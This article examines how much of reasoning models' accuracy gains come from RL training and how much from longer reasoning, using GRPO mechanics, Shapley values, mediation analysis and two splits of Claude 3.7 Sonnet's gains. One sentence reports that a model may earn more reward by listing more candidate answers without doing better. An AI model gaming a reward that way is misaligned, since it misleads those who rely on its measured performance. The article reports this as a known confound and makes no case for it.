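# Whether gains from RL training and from longer reasoning can be separated

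## Why RL training and longer reasoning arrive together

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its reasoning at length before answering. These models appeared in late 2024, beginning with OpenAI's o1, and they solve far more competition mathematics, programming and science problems than the models they were built from. They differ from those earlier models in two ways. Developers changed their weights (the numbers that determine what the network computes) through extra reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The models also write much more before answering. Because the training taught them to write more, researchers disagree about whether the gain in accuracy can be divided between the two causes and, if so, how much each contributes.

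### Tokens and chains of thought

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. To write, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats until it picks a special token that ends the response. Pre-training sets the model's weights by making it predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The model learns a good deal of mathematics this way, but pre-training never rewards it for solving a problem.

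A model's chain of thought is the text it writes between the question and its final answer. A prompt alone can produce one, so its effect can be measured without changing the model's weights. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, ran three ordinary chat models twice on the same questions, once with room for little more than the answer (32 or 64 tokens on most tests) and once with an instruction to reason and a cap of 2,048 tokens. Reasoning raised scores by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. One 7-billion-parameter model went from 16.8% to 84.3% on MATH. The gain was only 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, two multiple-choice tests that rely more on recalled knowledge. Longer reasoning can therefore help a great deal without further training, at least on mathematics. But the experiment compares almost no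 reasoning with some reasoning, and going from a thousand tokens to ten thousand may help much less.

### One step of RL training

RL training needs problems whose answers can be checked automatically, for example by a program that compares the final number with the known solution or runs submitted code against test cases. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, describes this training in unusual detail. The variant called R1-Zero started from a raw pre-trained model. A prompt template instructed the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The model was rewarded for a correct answer and for following the format, regardless of the content or length of its reasoning.

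The algorithm that turned these rewards into new weights was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In each training step the model answers 32 questions, 16 times each. Take one of those questions, leave the format reward aside, and suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right. Right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, so the group average is 0.25 and the standard deviation, which measures the spread, is about 0.43. GRPO gives each answer an "advantage":

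advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm assigns an answer's advantage to every token in it, then adjusts the weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely in that context and tokens with a negative one less likely. To keep the adjustment small, it limits how far a single update can move a token's probability and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy. An earlier method, PPO, trained a second network to estimate how well the model was likely to do on a question. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a lot of computing. When all 16 answers are right, or all 16 wrong, every reward equals the average, so the question contributes nothing to the update.

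This scheme assigns credit crudely, giving every token in an answer the same advantage. In a correct answer of 3,000 tokens, the decisive line gets no more credit than a detour or the step where the model checked its sum. Training therefore reinforces whatever tends to accompany correct answers, which may include length.

### How rewarding right answers rewards length

If eight answers in the group above were long and eight were short, and three of the long ones and one of the short ones were right, the average advantage would be about +0.29 for the long answers and −0.29 for the short ones. The update would therefore make long answers more likely, even though the reward has no term for length. Over thousands of steps, such updates add up, as they did in R1-Zero, whose responses lengthened steadily while its accuracy rose.

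Penalties for wrong answers can also make responses longer. Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *e3* that when a wrong answer ends within the token budget (the most tokens the model may write), the penalty also applies to the end token, so the model becomes less likely to stop at that point. In their runs, much of the lost probability went to continuations such as "Wait", followed by another check or another attempt. They tested the idea on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers into an equation that hits a target. When they removed the penalties for wrong answers but kept the rewards for right ones, response length and the number of attempts levelled off, and accuracy was worse.

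This second push can lengthen responses before the extra length helps. In another Countdown study, *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), penalties on wrong answers accounted for all of the early growth in length, when the weak model was not yet earning the reward for correct answers. Reward stalled in the runs where length rose sharply. (The original GRPO formula also divides by answer length, which reduces the per-token penalty on long wrong answers, a flaw that other papers cover.) Growth in response length alone is therefore poor evidence that the extra tokens improve the model's answers.

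Whether RL training teaches a model to use longer reasoning seems to depend on what the model could do beforehand. Setlur and colleagues argue that longer reasoning helps when a model is better at checking answers than at producing them, because it can reject a wrong answer and try again. A small Llama model had that advantage on Countdown, and its reasoning grew as they trained it with larger token budgets. On multiplication of long numbers it was bad at checking, so its reasoning grew less and extra tokens helped less. They then trained the same model to imitate worked examples that included checking products, and repeated the RL training. Its reasoning lengthened, and it could use budgets well beyond the one it had trained on. The comparison is fairly persuasive because it changes one ingredient, though it covers one 3-billion-parameter model and two toy tasks.

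RL training usually lengthens responses, but not always. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports RL runs on Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B in which the median response got shorter. Early in training, these models often rambled until the token budget ran out and never answered, so shorter responses may simply have let them finish. The selection argument still applies, because training favours short attempts when those are the ones that get rewarded.

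### What extra tokens can and cannot do

In theory, written steps should help because a transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. This limits how many operations it can carry out one after another before producing a token. Writing an intermediate result and reading it back allows it to carry out more. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T intermediate tokens can compute anything a logic circuit with T gates can, whereas without those tokens it can solve only a narrow class of highly parallel problems. When they trained small transformers on tasks that seem to need long sequences of dependent steps, such as repeated squaring, shallow networks failed without a chain of thought and succeeded with one. The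 theorem proves only that suitable weights exist. A particular model may not have them, and training has to find them.

The other benefit is the chance to correct mistakes. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified setting in which each guess fails independently with probability p, and the model recognises a right guess whenever it makes one. The chance that all k guesses fail is then p to the power k. With p at 0.8, one guess succeeds 20% of the time and at least one of eight succeeds 83% of the time. RL training can improve results at a fixed length by lowering p, so that each guess is more likely to be right, or through greater length by raising k, so that the model makes more guesses before it gives up.

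Real models recognise right guesses less reliably and sometimes abandon them. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that models often reach the correct answer some time before they stop reasoning, then move away from it. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, acknowledge that R1 still reasons more than it needs to on simple questions. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that accuracy commonly rises with reasoning length up to a point and then falls, and that wrong answers are often longer than right ones.

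*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) found that accuracy falls in such curves mostly because easy problems finish early, not because too much thinking makes models worse. Zhou, Rong and Lin interrupted chains of thought every 512 tokens and asked for an immediate answer. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy among the chains still running fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, even though the chains that kept running improved by 8.5 points. Easy problems had finished early and correctly, and their departure lowered the average of the remaining chains by 16.8 points. Longer reasoning did some real harm, but it was small. In 379 cases where the model already had a correct answer, letting it continue lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on average, and in 348 of those cases it kept the answer in all four fresh attempts. The models tested had at most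 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in much larger ones is uncertain. Such curves can mislead at any model size, however, because reasoning length depends on the difficulty of the problem as well as on the model.

Longer responses can also raise a score without reflecting greater ability. *Reinforcement Learning with Visually Attributable On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper on training models that interpret images, calls growing response length "a common confound" in this kind of training, because a model may pass more checks and earn more reward by listing more candidate answers, without interpreting images any better.

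### The question and what hangs on it

A developer pays for RL training once, but reasoning tokens cost money on every use. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models* says that users pay for these tokens even though they cannot see them. In an example from a reply on the company's forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer are billed as about 3,300 tokens, eleven times the price of the answer alone. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, calls it "critical" in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* to find out how much of the benefit comes from RL training and how much from longer reasoning. His *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) explains that if progress comes from using a hundred times as much computing per answer, the same chips can run only a hundredth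 as many copies of a new model, and laws that single out powerful models by their training compute will miss part of what makes them powerful. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord argues that most of the gain comes through longer reasoning and that this "lengthens timelines" to more capable AI. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, objects that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast and that the data on scaling RL are thin. The first objection would hold even if Ord were right about the shares, because relying on longer reasoning slows progress less if tokens soon become cheap.

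The gain is the trained model's measured accuracy minus that of the starting model, which is the model just before RL training. Each model reasons at its usual length, which tends to be longer for the trained model. The question is how much of the gain comes from the changed weights and how much from the extra tokens.

Comparing a model's accuracy before and after RL training can't show how much of the gain came from the training itself and how much from longer reasoning, because both changed. Separating them requires at least one of two measurements that ordinary use doesn't supply, either the trained model's accuracy at the old reasoning length or the starting model's accuracy at the new length. Experimenters can try to obtain these by cutting the trained model's reasoning short or making the starting model continue, but a model may behave differently under such intervention than when it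 chooses its own length.

Better measurement might not be enough to separate the gains, either. Suppose the earlier guesser, which is right 20% of the time, cannot tell a right guess from a wrong one before training. Making eight guesses doesn't help, because it has to pick one at random, so it still scores 20%. Now suppose that training leaves its guesses unchanged but teaches it to recognise a right one. It still scores 20% with one guess, but 83% with eight. Neither the training nor the extra length raises the score alone, but together they raise it by 63 points.

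## How one gain can be divided between two causes

The guesser that gained 63 points only when training and extra length came together is an extreme case, but any gain from RL training fits the same layout of four accuracies. Two belong to the starting weights, with short and with long reasoning, and two belong to the trained weights. In an invented example they might be:

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
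|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 20% | 30% |
| Trained weights | 30% | 80% |

The starting model reasons briefly and scores 20%, while the trained model reasons at length and scores 80%, a gain of 60 points. Ordinary use doesn't show how the starting model would score if it reasoned at length, or how the trained model would score if it reasoned briefly.

### The order of counting

Suppose training raises a model's accuracy from 20% to 30%, and longer reasoning then raises the trained model's accuracy from 30% to 80%. Counted in this order, training contributes 10 points and length contributes 50. Counting length first reverses the result, because longer reasoning takes the starting model from 20% to 30% and training then adds the other 50 points. Both calculations are correct, and both account for the whole gain. Two people who agree on all four accuracies can therefore disagree about whether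 training produced one sixth of the gain or five sixths.

The order matters here because the fixed-length training effect is 10 points when both models reason briefly and 50 when both reason at length. The length effect is likewise 10 points with the starting weights and 50 with the trained ones. The interaction is the difference between the two figures:

interaction = (trained, long) − (trained, short) − (starting, long) + (starting, short) = 80 − 30 − 30 + 20 = 40

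The 60 points therefore consist of 10 from training alone, 10 from length alone and 40 that appear only when both change. Whichever cause is counted second gets credit for the 40. If the accuracies were instead 20, 50, 40 and 70 (reading the table row by row), there would be no interaction, and training would get 20 points and length 30 in either order. The biologist Richard Lewontin raised the same difficulty about genes and environment, and it also arises in growth accounting in economics.

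An interaction can also be negative. If training and longer reasoning mostly fix the same mistakes, either one alone might raise accuracy from 20% to 50%, while both together raise it only to 60%. The interaction is then −20 points, and whichever cause is counted first is credited with 30 of the 40 points gained.

Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?*, filled in a complete table of this kind for coding agents, AI systems that write and repair programs. They had six language models try to repair 194 short programs that had failed their tests. Each model worked on each program under all eight combinations of three kinds of help, from none to all three: a planning step of up to 2,048 tokens, a written specification of what the program should do, and a report on which tests had failed. Every run started from the same failed program and ended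 with one revision under the same rules, so differences between cells came from the help. The interactions between pairs were all negative or about zero.

The planning step is the part of the experiment closest to longer reasoning. Averaged over the combinations of the other two kinds of help, its benefit fell from 13.1 to 0.7 percentage points in the share of hidden tests passed as Lyu and colleagues moved from less to more capable models. Better weights made extra tokens less useful, which is the opposite of the interaction between weights and length in the invented example. This doesn't show whether the interaction is positive or negative for RL training, because the six models also differ in size and developer. Lyu and colleagues also point out that a ceiling may explain some negative interactions. A model that already passes 95% of the tests can gain at most 5 points.

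### Splitting the interaction equally

The usual way to avoid choosing an order is to average over all of them. The result is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the winnings of a group of players who cooperate. With two causes there are only two orders:

training's share = ½ × (30 − 20) + ½ × (80 − 30) = 30

Length also gets 30 points, and the shares add up to the gain of 60.

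Averaging follows from three axioms, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives in its entry *Shapley value*. Efficiency means that the shares of the players who can affect the result add up to the total, so a player who never affects the result gets nothing. Symmetry means that swapping the players' names swaps their shares and changes nothing else. Linearity means that if one game is the sum of two others, each player's share in it is the sum of that player's shares in the two. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all three axioms.

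The 60-point gain can be split into three simpler games that show what each axiom contributes. In the first, training is worth 10 points and length is worth nothing, so by efficiency training gets all 10. In the second, length is worth 10 points and training nothing, so length gets all 10. In the third, neither cause is worth anything alone, but together they are worth 40. Swapping the two causes doesn't change this game, so by symmetry each gets 20. By linearity, each cause's share of the full gain is the sum of its shares in the three games, which is 30 points.

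Symmetry alone therefore determines how the 40 points are divided, and no measurement supports that division. A rule that always gave the whole interaction to length would also satisfy efficiency and linearity. Equal treatment is harder to defend here than between two business partners with equal claims, because RL training causes the extra length and not the reverse.

An equal split can also hide how much a developer could gain without RL training. Accuracies of 20, 50, 50 and 80 involve no interaction, yet the Shapley value again gives 30 points to each cause. With these numbers, a developer could gain 30 points just by making the starting model reason for longer. With the original numbers the same step would gain 10, so the case for paying for RL training is very different even though the shares are the same.

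AI researchers have used Shapley values to divide other kinds of progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how much of the improvement in pre-trained models between 2012 and 2023 came from scaling (larger models and more data) and how much from better algorithms. Most of the combinations they needed did not exist, since nobody had trained a 2012 design at the scale of 2021. They therefore fitted an equation to about 230 models, predicting each model's error from its size, training data and year, and used it to fill in the missing combinations. Scaling got 60–95% of the credit and algorithms 5–40%. The split depended heavily on which two models were compared. Algorithms got about 41% of the credit for the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, but only about 7% for that from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3.

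Ho and colleagues acknowledge that scaling and better algorithms tended to arrive together, so their effects are hard to separate in the data. Their main equation also assumes that a year of algorithmic progress saves the same proportion of computing at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reason to doubt this assumption, because it attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates to two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, and a better balance between model size and training data. The estimate relies on extrapolation. If it is roughly right, much of what looked like steady algorithmic progress appeared only because developers were also using more computing, and any split between the two causes has to divide a large gain that depended on both.

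### How the scale changes the interaction

Whether training and longer reasoning interact can depend on the scale used to measure accuracy. For example, a model's accuracy might be 10% with short reasoning and 30% with long reasoning before training, and 30% with short reasoning and 62% with long reasoning after training. Each cause alone adds 20 percentage points, so without an interaction the two together would bring accuracy to 50%. The interaction is the remaining 12 points. Measured in odds, there is almost no interaction, because each cause alone multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 3.9, and applying both multipliers to the starting odds gives an accuracy of about 62%.

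Statisticians often convert percentages to log-odds instead. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

In log-odds, the four accuracies are −2.20, −0.85, −0.85 and 0.49, and the interaction is 0.49 + 0.85 + 0.85 − 2.20, or about zero. Either cause alone multiplies the odds by about 3.86. Together they multiply them by about 14.7, close to the 14.9 expected if the effects were independent. On a ratio scale, the interaction turns negative, because each cause alone triples accuracy, so the two together should raise it to 90%, but it reaches only 62%.

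None of these scales is the single correct one. Percentage points measure how many more problems are solved, which is what users care about. Log-odds adjust more for the ceiling at 100%, because a rise from 90% to 95% is much larger in log-odds than a rise from 50% to 55%. A claim that training and longer reasoning "reinforce each other" is incomplete unless the scale is specified.

Some interactions, however, remain under any change of scale. The guesser's accuracies were 20, 20, 20 and 83, so training alone added nothing and training with eight guesses added 63 points. Stretching or squeezing the axis can change the size of a gain, but it can't create one where accuracy didn't change or remove one where it rose. It also can't turn a loss into a gain, so the interaction remains if training lowers accuracy at short lengths and raises it at long ones. A reversal of this kind is much better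 evidence of an interaction than a gap of 12 points.

Shares of credit are sometimes less sensitive to the scale than interactions are. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used Shapley values to divide progress in image recognition and credited algorithms with 25–70% of the improvement in most comparisons. The results held up when they repeated the calculation in log-odds. This check is worth making, but Shapley values still divide the interaction equally on both scales.

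### Length as something that training changes

The four-cell table treats weights and length as if each could be set separately, but RL training changes both. This makes length a mediator, a variable that a cause changes and that then affects the outcome. Medical researchers have studied mediators for decades, because a drug may act on a disease both directly and through something else it changes.

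To apply their definitions, write Y(w, l) for the accuracy of weights w at reasoning length l, where w is 0 for the starting weights and 1 for the trained ones. Let L0 be the length at which the starting model reasons when nobody intervenes, and L1 the length at which the trained model does. The whole gain, or total effect, is:

total effect = Y(1, L1) − Y(0, L0)

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, analysed when researchers can separate a direct effect from one that passes through a mediator. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first published in 2001, gave general formulas for both. The controlled direct effect is the difference that training makes when an experimenter sets both models to the same length:

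controlled direct effect at length l = Y(1, l) − Y(0, l)

This is the fixed-length training effect under another name. The natural direct effect instead keeps reasoning on each problem at the length the starting model would have used:

natural direct effect = Y(1, L0) − Y(0, L0)

The natural indirect effect keeps the starting weights and gives them the trained model's lengths:

natural indirect effect = Y(0, L1) − Y(0, L0)

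Pearl illustrates how much the controlled and natural direct effects can differ using a patient who takes aspirin only when taking a certain drug. The drug works for this patient only with aspirin. Its natural direct effect is zero, because the patient takes no aspirin without the drug, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. If doctors give aspirin in both conditions, the controlled direct effect is positive. Similarly, training the guesser adds nothing to its score at one guess, its natural length before training, but adds 63 points at eight guesses.

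In the 60-point example, suppose that the starting model always reasons briefly and the trained model always reasons at length. Each quantity then needs the following cells:

| Quantity | Cells needed | Value in points |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect, short | trained short, starting short | 10 |
| Controlled direct effect, long | trained long, starting long | 50 |
| Natural direct effect | trained short, starting short | 10 |
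| Natural indirect effect | starting long, starting short | 10 |
| Total indirect effect, Y(1, L1) − Y(1, L0) | trained long, trained short | 50 |
| Interaction | all four | 40 |

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to only 20 of the 60 points, because neither includes the interaction. Pearl proved that the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. In the example, keeping the trained weights but going back to short reasoning changes accuracy by −50 points, so the total effect is 10 − (−50) = 60 points. The 50 points that longer reasoning adds with the trained weights are the total indirect effect, which includes the whole interaction.

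An experimenter can divide the whole gain into 10 points for training and 50 for length by cutting the trained model's reasoning short, without measuring the starting model's accuracy at long lengths. This division credits the entire interaction to length. The opposite division, with 10 points for length and 50 for training, requires the starting model to reason at length. Experimenters usually lack that measurement, because a chain of thought is easy to cut short but a model that has finished writes nothing more unless it is made to continue. When the interaction is positive, experiments that only shorten reasoning will therefore favour length, however accurate the starting model would be at long lengths.

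AI researchers avoid one obstacle that medical researchers face. To measure a drug's natural direct effect, doctors would need to give each treated patient the amount of aspirin that patient would have taken without the drug. As Pearl explains, this means testing the same person under both conditions, which is rarely feasible. Robins and Greenland showed that when the exposure and the mediator interact, direct and indirect effects cannot be separated even in a trial that randomly assigns both the exposure and a treatment that blocks the mediator. A model, however, can attempt the same problem many times, with its weights from before or after training and no memory of earlier attempts. An experimenter can record how long the starting model reasons on each problem and then hold the trained model to those lengths. Repeated runs make the natural effects measurable in principle, but researchers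 must still choose which cause to credit with the interaction.

Robins and Greenland also pointed out that, despite an interaction, researchers can estimate how much of the harm from an exposure would disappear if doctors controlled the mediator. The counterpart for reasoning models is how much of the gain would disappear if a developer held both models to the same reasoning length. Holding both to short reasoning would remove 50 of the 60 points, while holding both to long reasoning would remove only 10. Both figures are useful in practice, but neither measures the share of the gain due to length.

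The division needs one more part when the starting model already reasons at length on some problems. Suppose it does so on a quarter of them, the trained model does so on three quarters, and the accuracies are those in the original table whichever problems these are. Accuracy then rises from 22.5% to 67.5%, a gain of 45 points. Epidemiologists would divide this into four parts:

- Training adds 10 points that need no long reasoning.
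- The interaction adds another 10 (40 × ¼) on the problems where the starting model already reasoned at length.
- The interaction adds 20 (40 × ½) on the problems where training caused the long reasoning.
- Length alone adds 5 (10 × ½).

The 10 points of interaction on problems where the model's reasoning was long from the start belong fairly clearly to training, since training didn't cause the length there. The natural direct effect, which is 20 points, includes them. Only the 20 points of interaction where training both caused the length and made it more useful remain in dispute. The disputed part can therefore be smaller when the starting model already reasons at length.

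### What counts as the same length

All these formulas contain terms such as Y(1, L0), the trained model's accuracy at the starting model's length. Using them assumes that such a term has a single value, so that any method of holding the model to 1,000 tokens would produce the same accuracy. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) notes that definitions of a direct effect differ over what it means for the mediator to have "remained unchanged". When the mediator is reasoning length, the direct effect also depends on how the experimenter holds the length fixed.

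Consider a trained model that attempts 100 problems. It finishes 40 of them within 1,000 tokens and gets 36 of those right. On the other 60 it writes about 4,000 tokens and gets 42 right, for a total of 78%. Five methods of measuring its accuracy "at 1,000 tokens" could give these invented results:

| Method | What the experimenter does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cuts every response off at 1,000 tokens and marks unfinished ones wrong | 36% |
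| Forced answers | Stops the reasoning at 1,000 tokens and makes the model answer at once | 51% |
| Interpolation | Measures accuracy at 500 and 2,000 tokens and estimates the value between them | 53% |
| Effort setting | Chooses a setting at which responses average 1,000 tokens | 60% |
| Choosing samples by length | Keeps only the responses that ended within 1,000 tokens | 90% |

If the starting model scores 40% at its usual length of 1,000 tokens, the fixed-length training effect ranges from −4 to +50 points.

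Truncation gives the lowest figure because it scores an unfinished attempt as wrong, even if the model could have gone on to answer correctly. Forced answers, one of the two forms of budget forcing, give some credit for unfinished work. In the example, 15 of the 60 interrupted attempts produce a right answer. But the interruption may come halfway through a calculation, and a model told in advance that it had only 1,000 tokens might have chosen a quicker method.

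An effort setting allows that kind of planning because the model receives the instruction before it begins. But the setting controls the average length, not the length on each problem. Two models can both average 2,000 tokens while one writes 2,000 on every problem and the other writes 500 on easy problems and 3,500 on hard ones. Part of the second model's advantage would come from allocating its tokens well, and it isn't obvious whether that skill should count as training or as length. Developers may also have trained the model to respond to the setting, in which case the setting's effect depends partly on the weights, which it is supposed to leave unchanged.

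Interpolation estimates a point on the accuracy-token curve from measured points on either side. If forced answers score 42% at 500 tokens and 64% at 2,000, a straight line on a logarithmic token axis gives 53% at 1,000, because 1,000 is halfway between 500 and 2,000 on that axis. Any faults in the method used to measure those points also affect the estimate. A straight line misses bends in the curve, which is why the estimate here differs from the 51% measured directly.

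Choosing samples by length doesn't alter the responses, but it changes which problems are counted. The 90% comes from the 40 problems that the model finished quickly, which are mostly the easy ones, as in the curves that Zhou, Rong and Lin analyzed. An experimenter can reduce this distortion by sampling many responses to each problem and comparing short and long responses to the same problem. Even then, a response is often short because the model happened to find the solution early, so its length is partly a result of success.

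A model may stop reasoning well before its token limit, so equal token budgets don't guarantee equal reasoning lengths. An experimenter also can't measure how the RL-trained weights perform with short reasoning by repeating the training with a small budget, because that would produce a third set of weights, adapted to short reasoning.

The choice of method should depend on the purpose. Pearl similarly says that when effects are not simply additive, researchers should hold a mediator at the value that represents the policy they care about. Truncation suits a developer whose product cuts responses off at a fixed limit, and an effort setting suits one whose users choose between fast and slow answers. Wanting to know how much training improved the model "itself" doesn't favor any one method, and the five figures for one model could all be correct.

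The starting model's accuracy at long lengths is also hard to measure, because a model that stops at 1,000 tokens will usually stop there even with a larger token budget. The experimenter can use the other form of budget forcing, forced continuation, which removes the token that ends the reasoning and adds a word such as "Wait". Suppose the starting model then writes 4,000 tokens and still scores 20%. It may be unable to benefit from longer reasoning, in which case the interaction is large. Or the forced text may be mostly repetition, and the same model would do better if something led it to explore new approaches. Both explanations fit the measured accuracy, so distinguishing them requires another way to make the starting model reason at length.

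## Two splits of the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, let outsiders try to separate the gains from training and longer reasoning in a commercial model. Users can turn its long reasoning, called extended thinking, on or off. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) states that "the very same model" answers in both modes, so the switch changes the reasoning but not the weights. Two analyses used the same scores and token counts to compare the model in both modes with its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training and longer reasoning each accounted for about half of the gain in one analysis, while longer reasoning accounted for 63% to 92% of it in the other, depending on the test.

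### Ho and Berg's even split

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI published *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* in August 2025. They wanted to compare the new method of improving models with the old one, which was to use more compute in pre-training. They measured the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have had to multiply the older model's pre-training compute to match the newer model's score.

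To calculate it, they took a family of models with known or estimated pre-training compute and fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's benchmark score from that compute. They then used the curve in reverse, starting from the reasoning model's score and finding the compute at which the curve reaches it:

compute-equivalent gain = (compute at which the curve reaches the new score) ÷ (pre-training compute of the older model)

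GPT-4o was probably the predecessor of OpenAI's o1. To reach o1's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, by scaling up pre-training, OpenAI would have needed roughly nine times GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Ho and Berg think the reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the compute.

Dividing a gain between training and longer reasoning requires scoring the new weights both with and without long reasoning, which was possible with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ho and Berg calculated one gain for the move from 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version) to 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, and three more for the move to 3.7 Sonnet with different thinking budgets. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. They then divided the gains with extended thinking by the gain without it to get the factor for longer reasoning alone,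 which was about as large as the factor for training. If the total gain is 10, each factor is about 3.2, since the two multiply to give the total.

Ho and Berg call their estimates "highly uncertain". They had few models to fit and ignored progress in pre-training methods. Newer models in a family usually have better methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve attributes too much of the improvement to compute and rises too steeply. A small increase in compute then seems enough to match the reasoning model, and the compute-equivalent gain comes out too low. This error may have little effect on the split, however. If the S-shaped curve is the standard logistic one, a slope that is too steep shrinks the logarithms of both factors in the same proportion.

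Another possible error affects only the factor for training. Ho and Berg divide by their estimate of the compute Anthropic spent on 3.5 Sonnet, not by the compute that the curve associates with its score. If 3.5 Sonnet already did better than the curve predicts, that advantage counts as a benefit of 3.7's training. The factor for length compares two points on the curve, so this error doesn't affect it.

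The even split also applies only to the mathematics and science tests they used. When Ho and Berg compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on a wider range of benchmarks, about 10% of them showed essentially no improvement. There was hardly any gain to split on GeoBench, where a model guesses a photograph's location.

### Ord's accuracy-token curve

People who think RL training makes models more capable, apart from any longer reasoning, often point out that reasoning models beat their predecessors even with thinking turned off. Ord replied in October 2025 that these models still write more than their predecessors when thinking is off. Ho and Berg had reported that 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, and that extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg treated this as a source of uncertainty,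 while Ord included it in the calculation.

For each benchmark, Ord plotted 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy against the average number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic axis, and drew a straight line through the points. The line gives an estimate of how 3.7 Sonnet would score if it wrote as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet. Ord calls the difference between that estimate and 3.5 Sonnet's score the "RL boost", and credits the rest of the gain to longer reasoning. OTIS Mock AIME, the last test in the table, imitates a difficult American mathematics competition.

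| Benchmark | RL boost (points) | Gain from length (points) | Length's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The 28-point gain on MATH level 5, the hardest problems in that set, required responses up to 30 times as long as 3.5 Sonnet's. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) lists the same price per token for 3.7 Sonnet as for its predecessors, so these responses cost up to 30 times as much.

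A straight line on a logarithmic axis describes this model's behavior reasonably well over the measured range. Anthropic reports that 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on mathematics questions rises logarithmically with the number of thinking tokens allowed. It also notes that the model generally stops before using its whole budget, which is a good reason to plot the tokens the model wrote, as Ord did, rather than the tokens it was allowed.

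In mediation analysis, the RL boost estimates the natural direct effect, and Ord's gain from length estimates the total indirect effect, which includes any interaction. The match is only approximate because Ord's curve holds the average length constant rather than the length on each problem.

### Why the same data gave two answers

Ho and Berg drew the line between training and reasoning length in a different place from Ord, and they measured the gain in different units. The order of counting does not explain their disagreement, because they all changed the weights first and the length second.

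Ho and Berg credited training with the whole gain from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, even though the newer model already wrote two to three times as much. Ord credited training only with the gain at the older model's length, and attributed the gain from the extra tokens to length. On MATH level 5, Ord's line rises 28 points for 30 times the tokens, or about 19 points for every tenfold increase, so doubling or tripling the length is worth 6 to 9 points. Counting these points as training, along with the 6-point RL boost, raises training's share of the 34-point gain from 18% to between 34% and 44%.

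The unit matters too. Ord counted percentage points, while Ho and Berg compared multiples of compute. With a logistic curve, the log-odds of a correct answer rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × log(compute)

Equal steps in log compute therefore produce equal steps in log-odds. If 3.5 Sonnet lies on the curve, splitting the logarithm of the compute-equivalent gain gives the same shares as splitting the gain in log-odds. A few percentage points near 0% make a large difference in log-odds, and on Mock AIME the points near 0% are the early ones, which are credited to training.

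Mock AIME can show both differences at work. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, describes the slope of 3.7 Sonnet's line on this test as the one that would take accuracy from 20% to 80% with 100 times the tokens, or 30 points for every tenfold increase. Suppose that 3.5 Sonnet scored 5%. Training's share of the 49-point gain would then be:

| Where training's part ends | In percentage points | In log-odds |
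|---|---|---|
| At 3.5 Sonnet's length | 8% | 20% |
| At 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking | 27–37% | 46–56% |

The top left cell is Ord's result, and the bottom right is close to Ho and Berg's even split. Most of the difference between them comes from the choice of boundary, and the rest comes from the choice of unit. The right-hand column depends on the assumed starting score. With 10% instead of 5%, the bottom right cell would be 39–50%. On a test where the older model already solved half the problems, switching to log-odds would lower training's share, because above 50% log-odds give more weight to gains at higher scores, which is where the gain from length lies.

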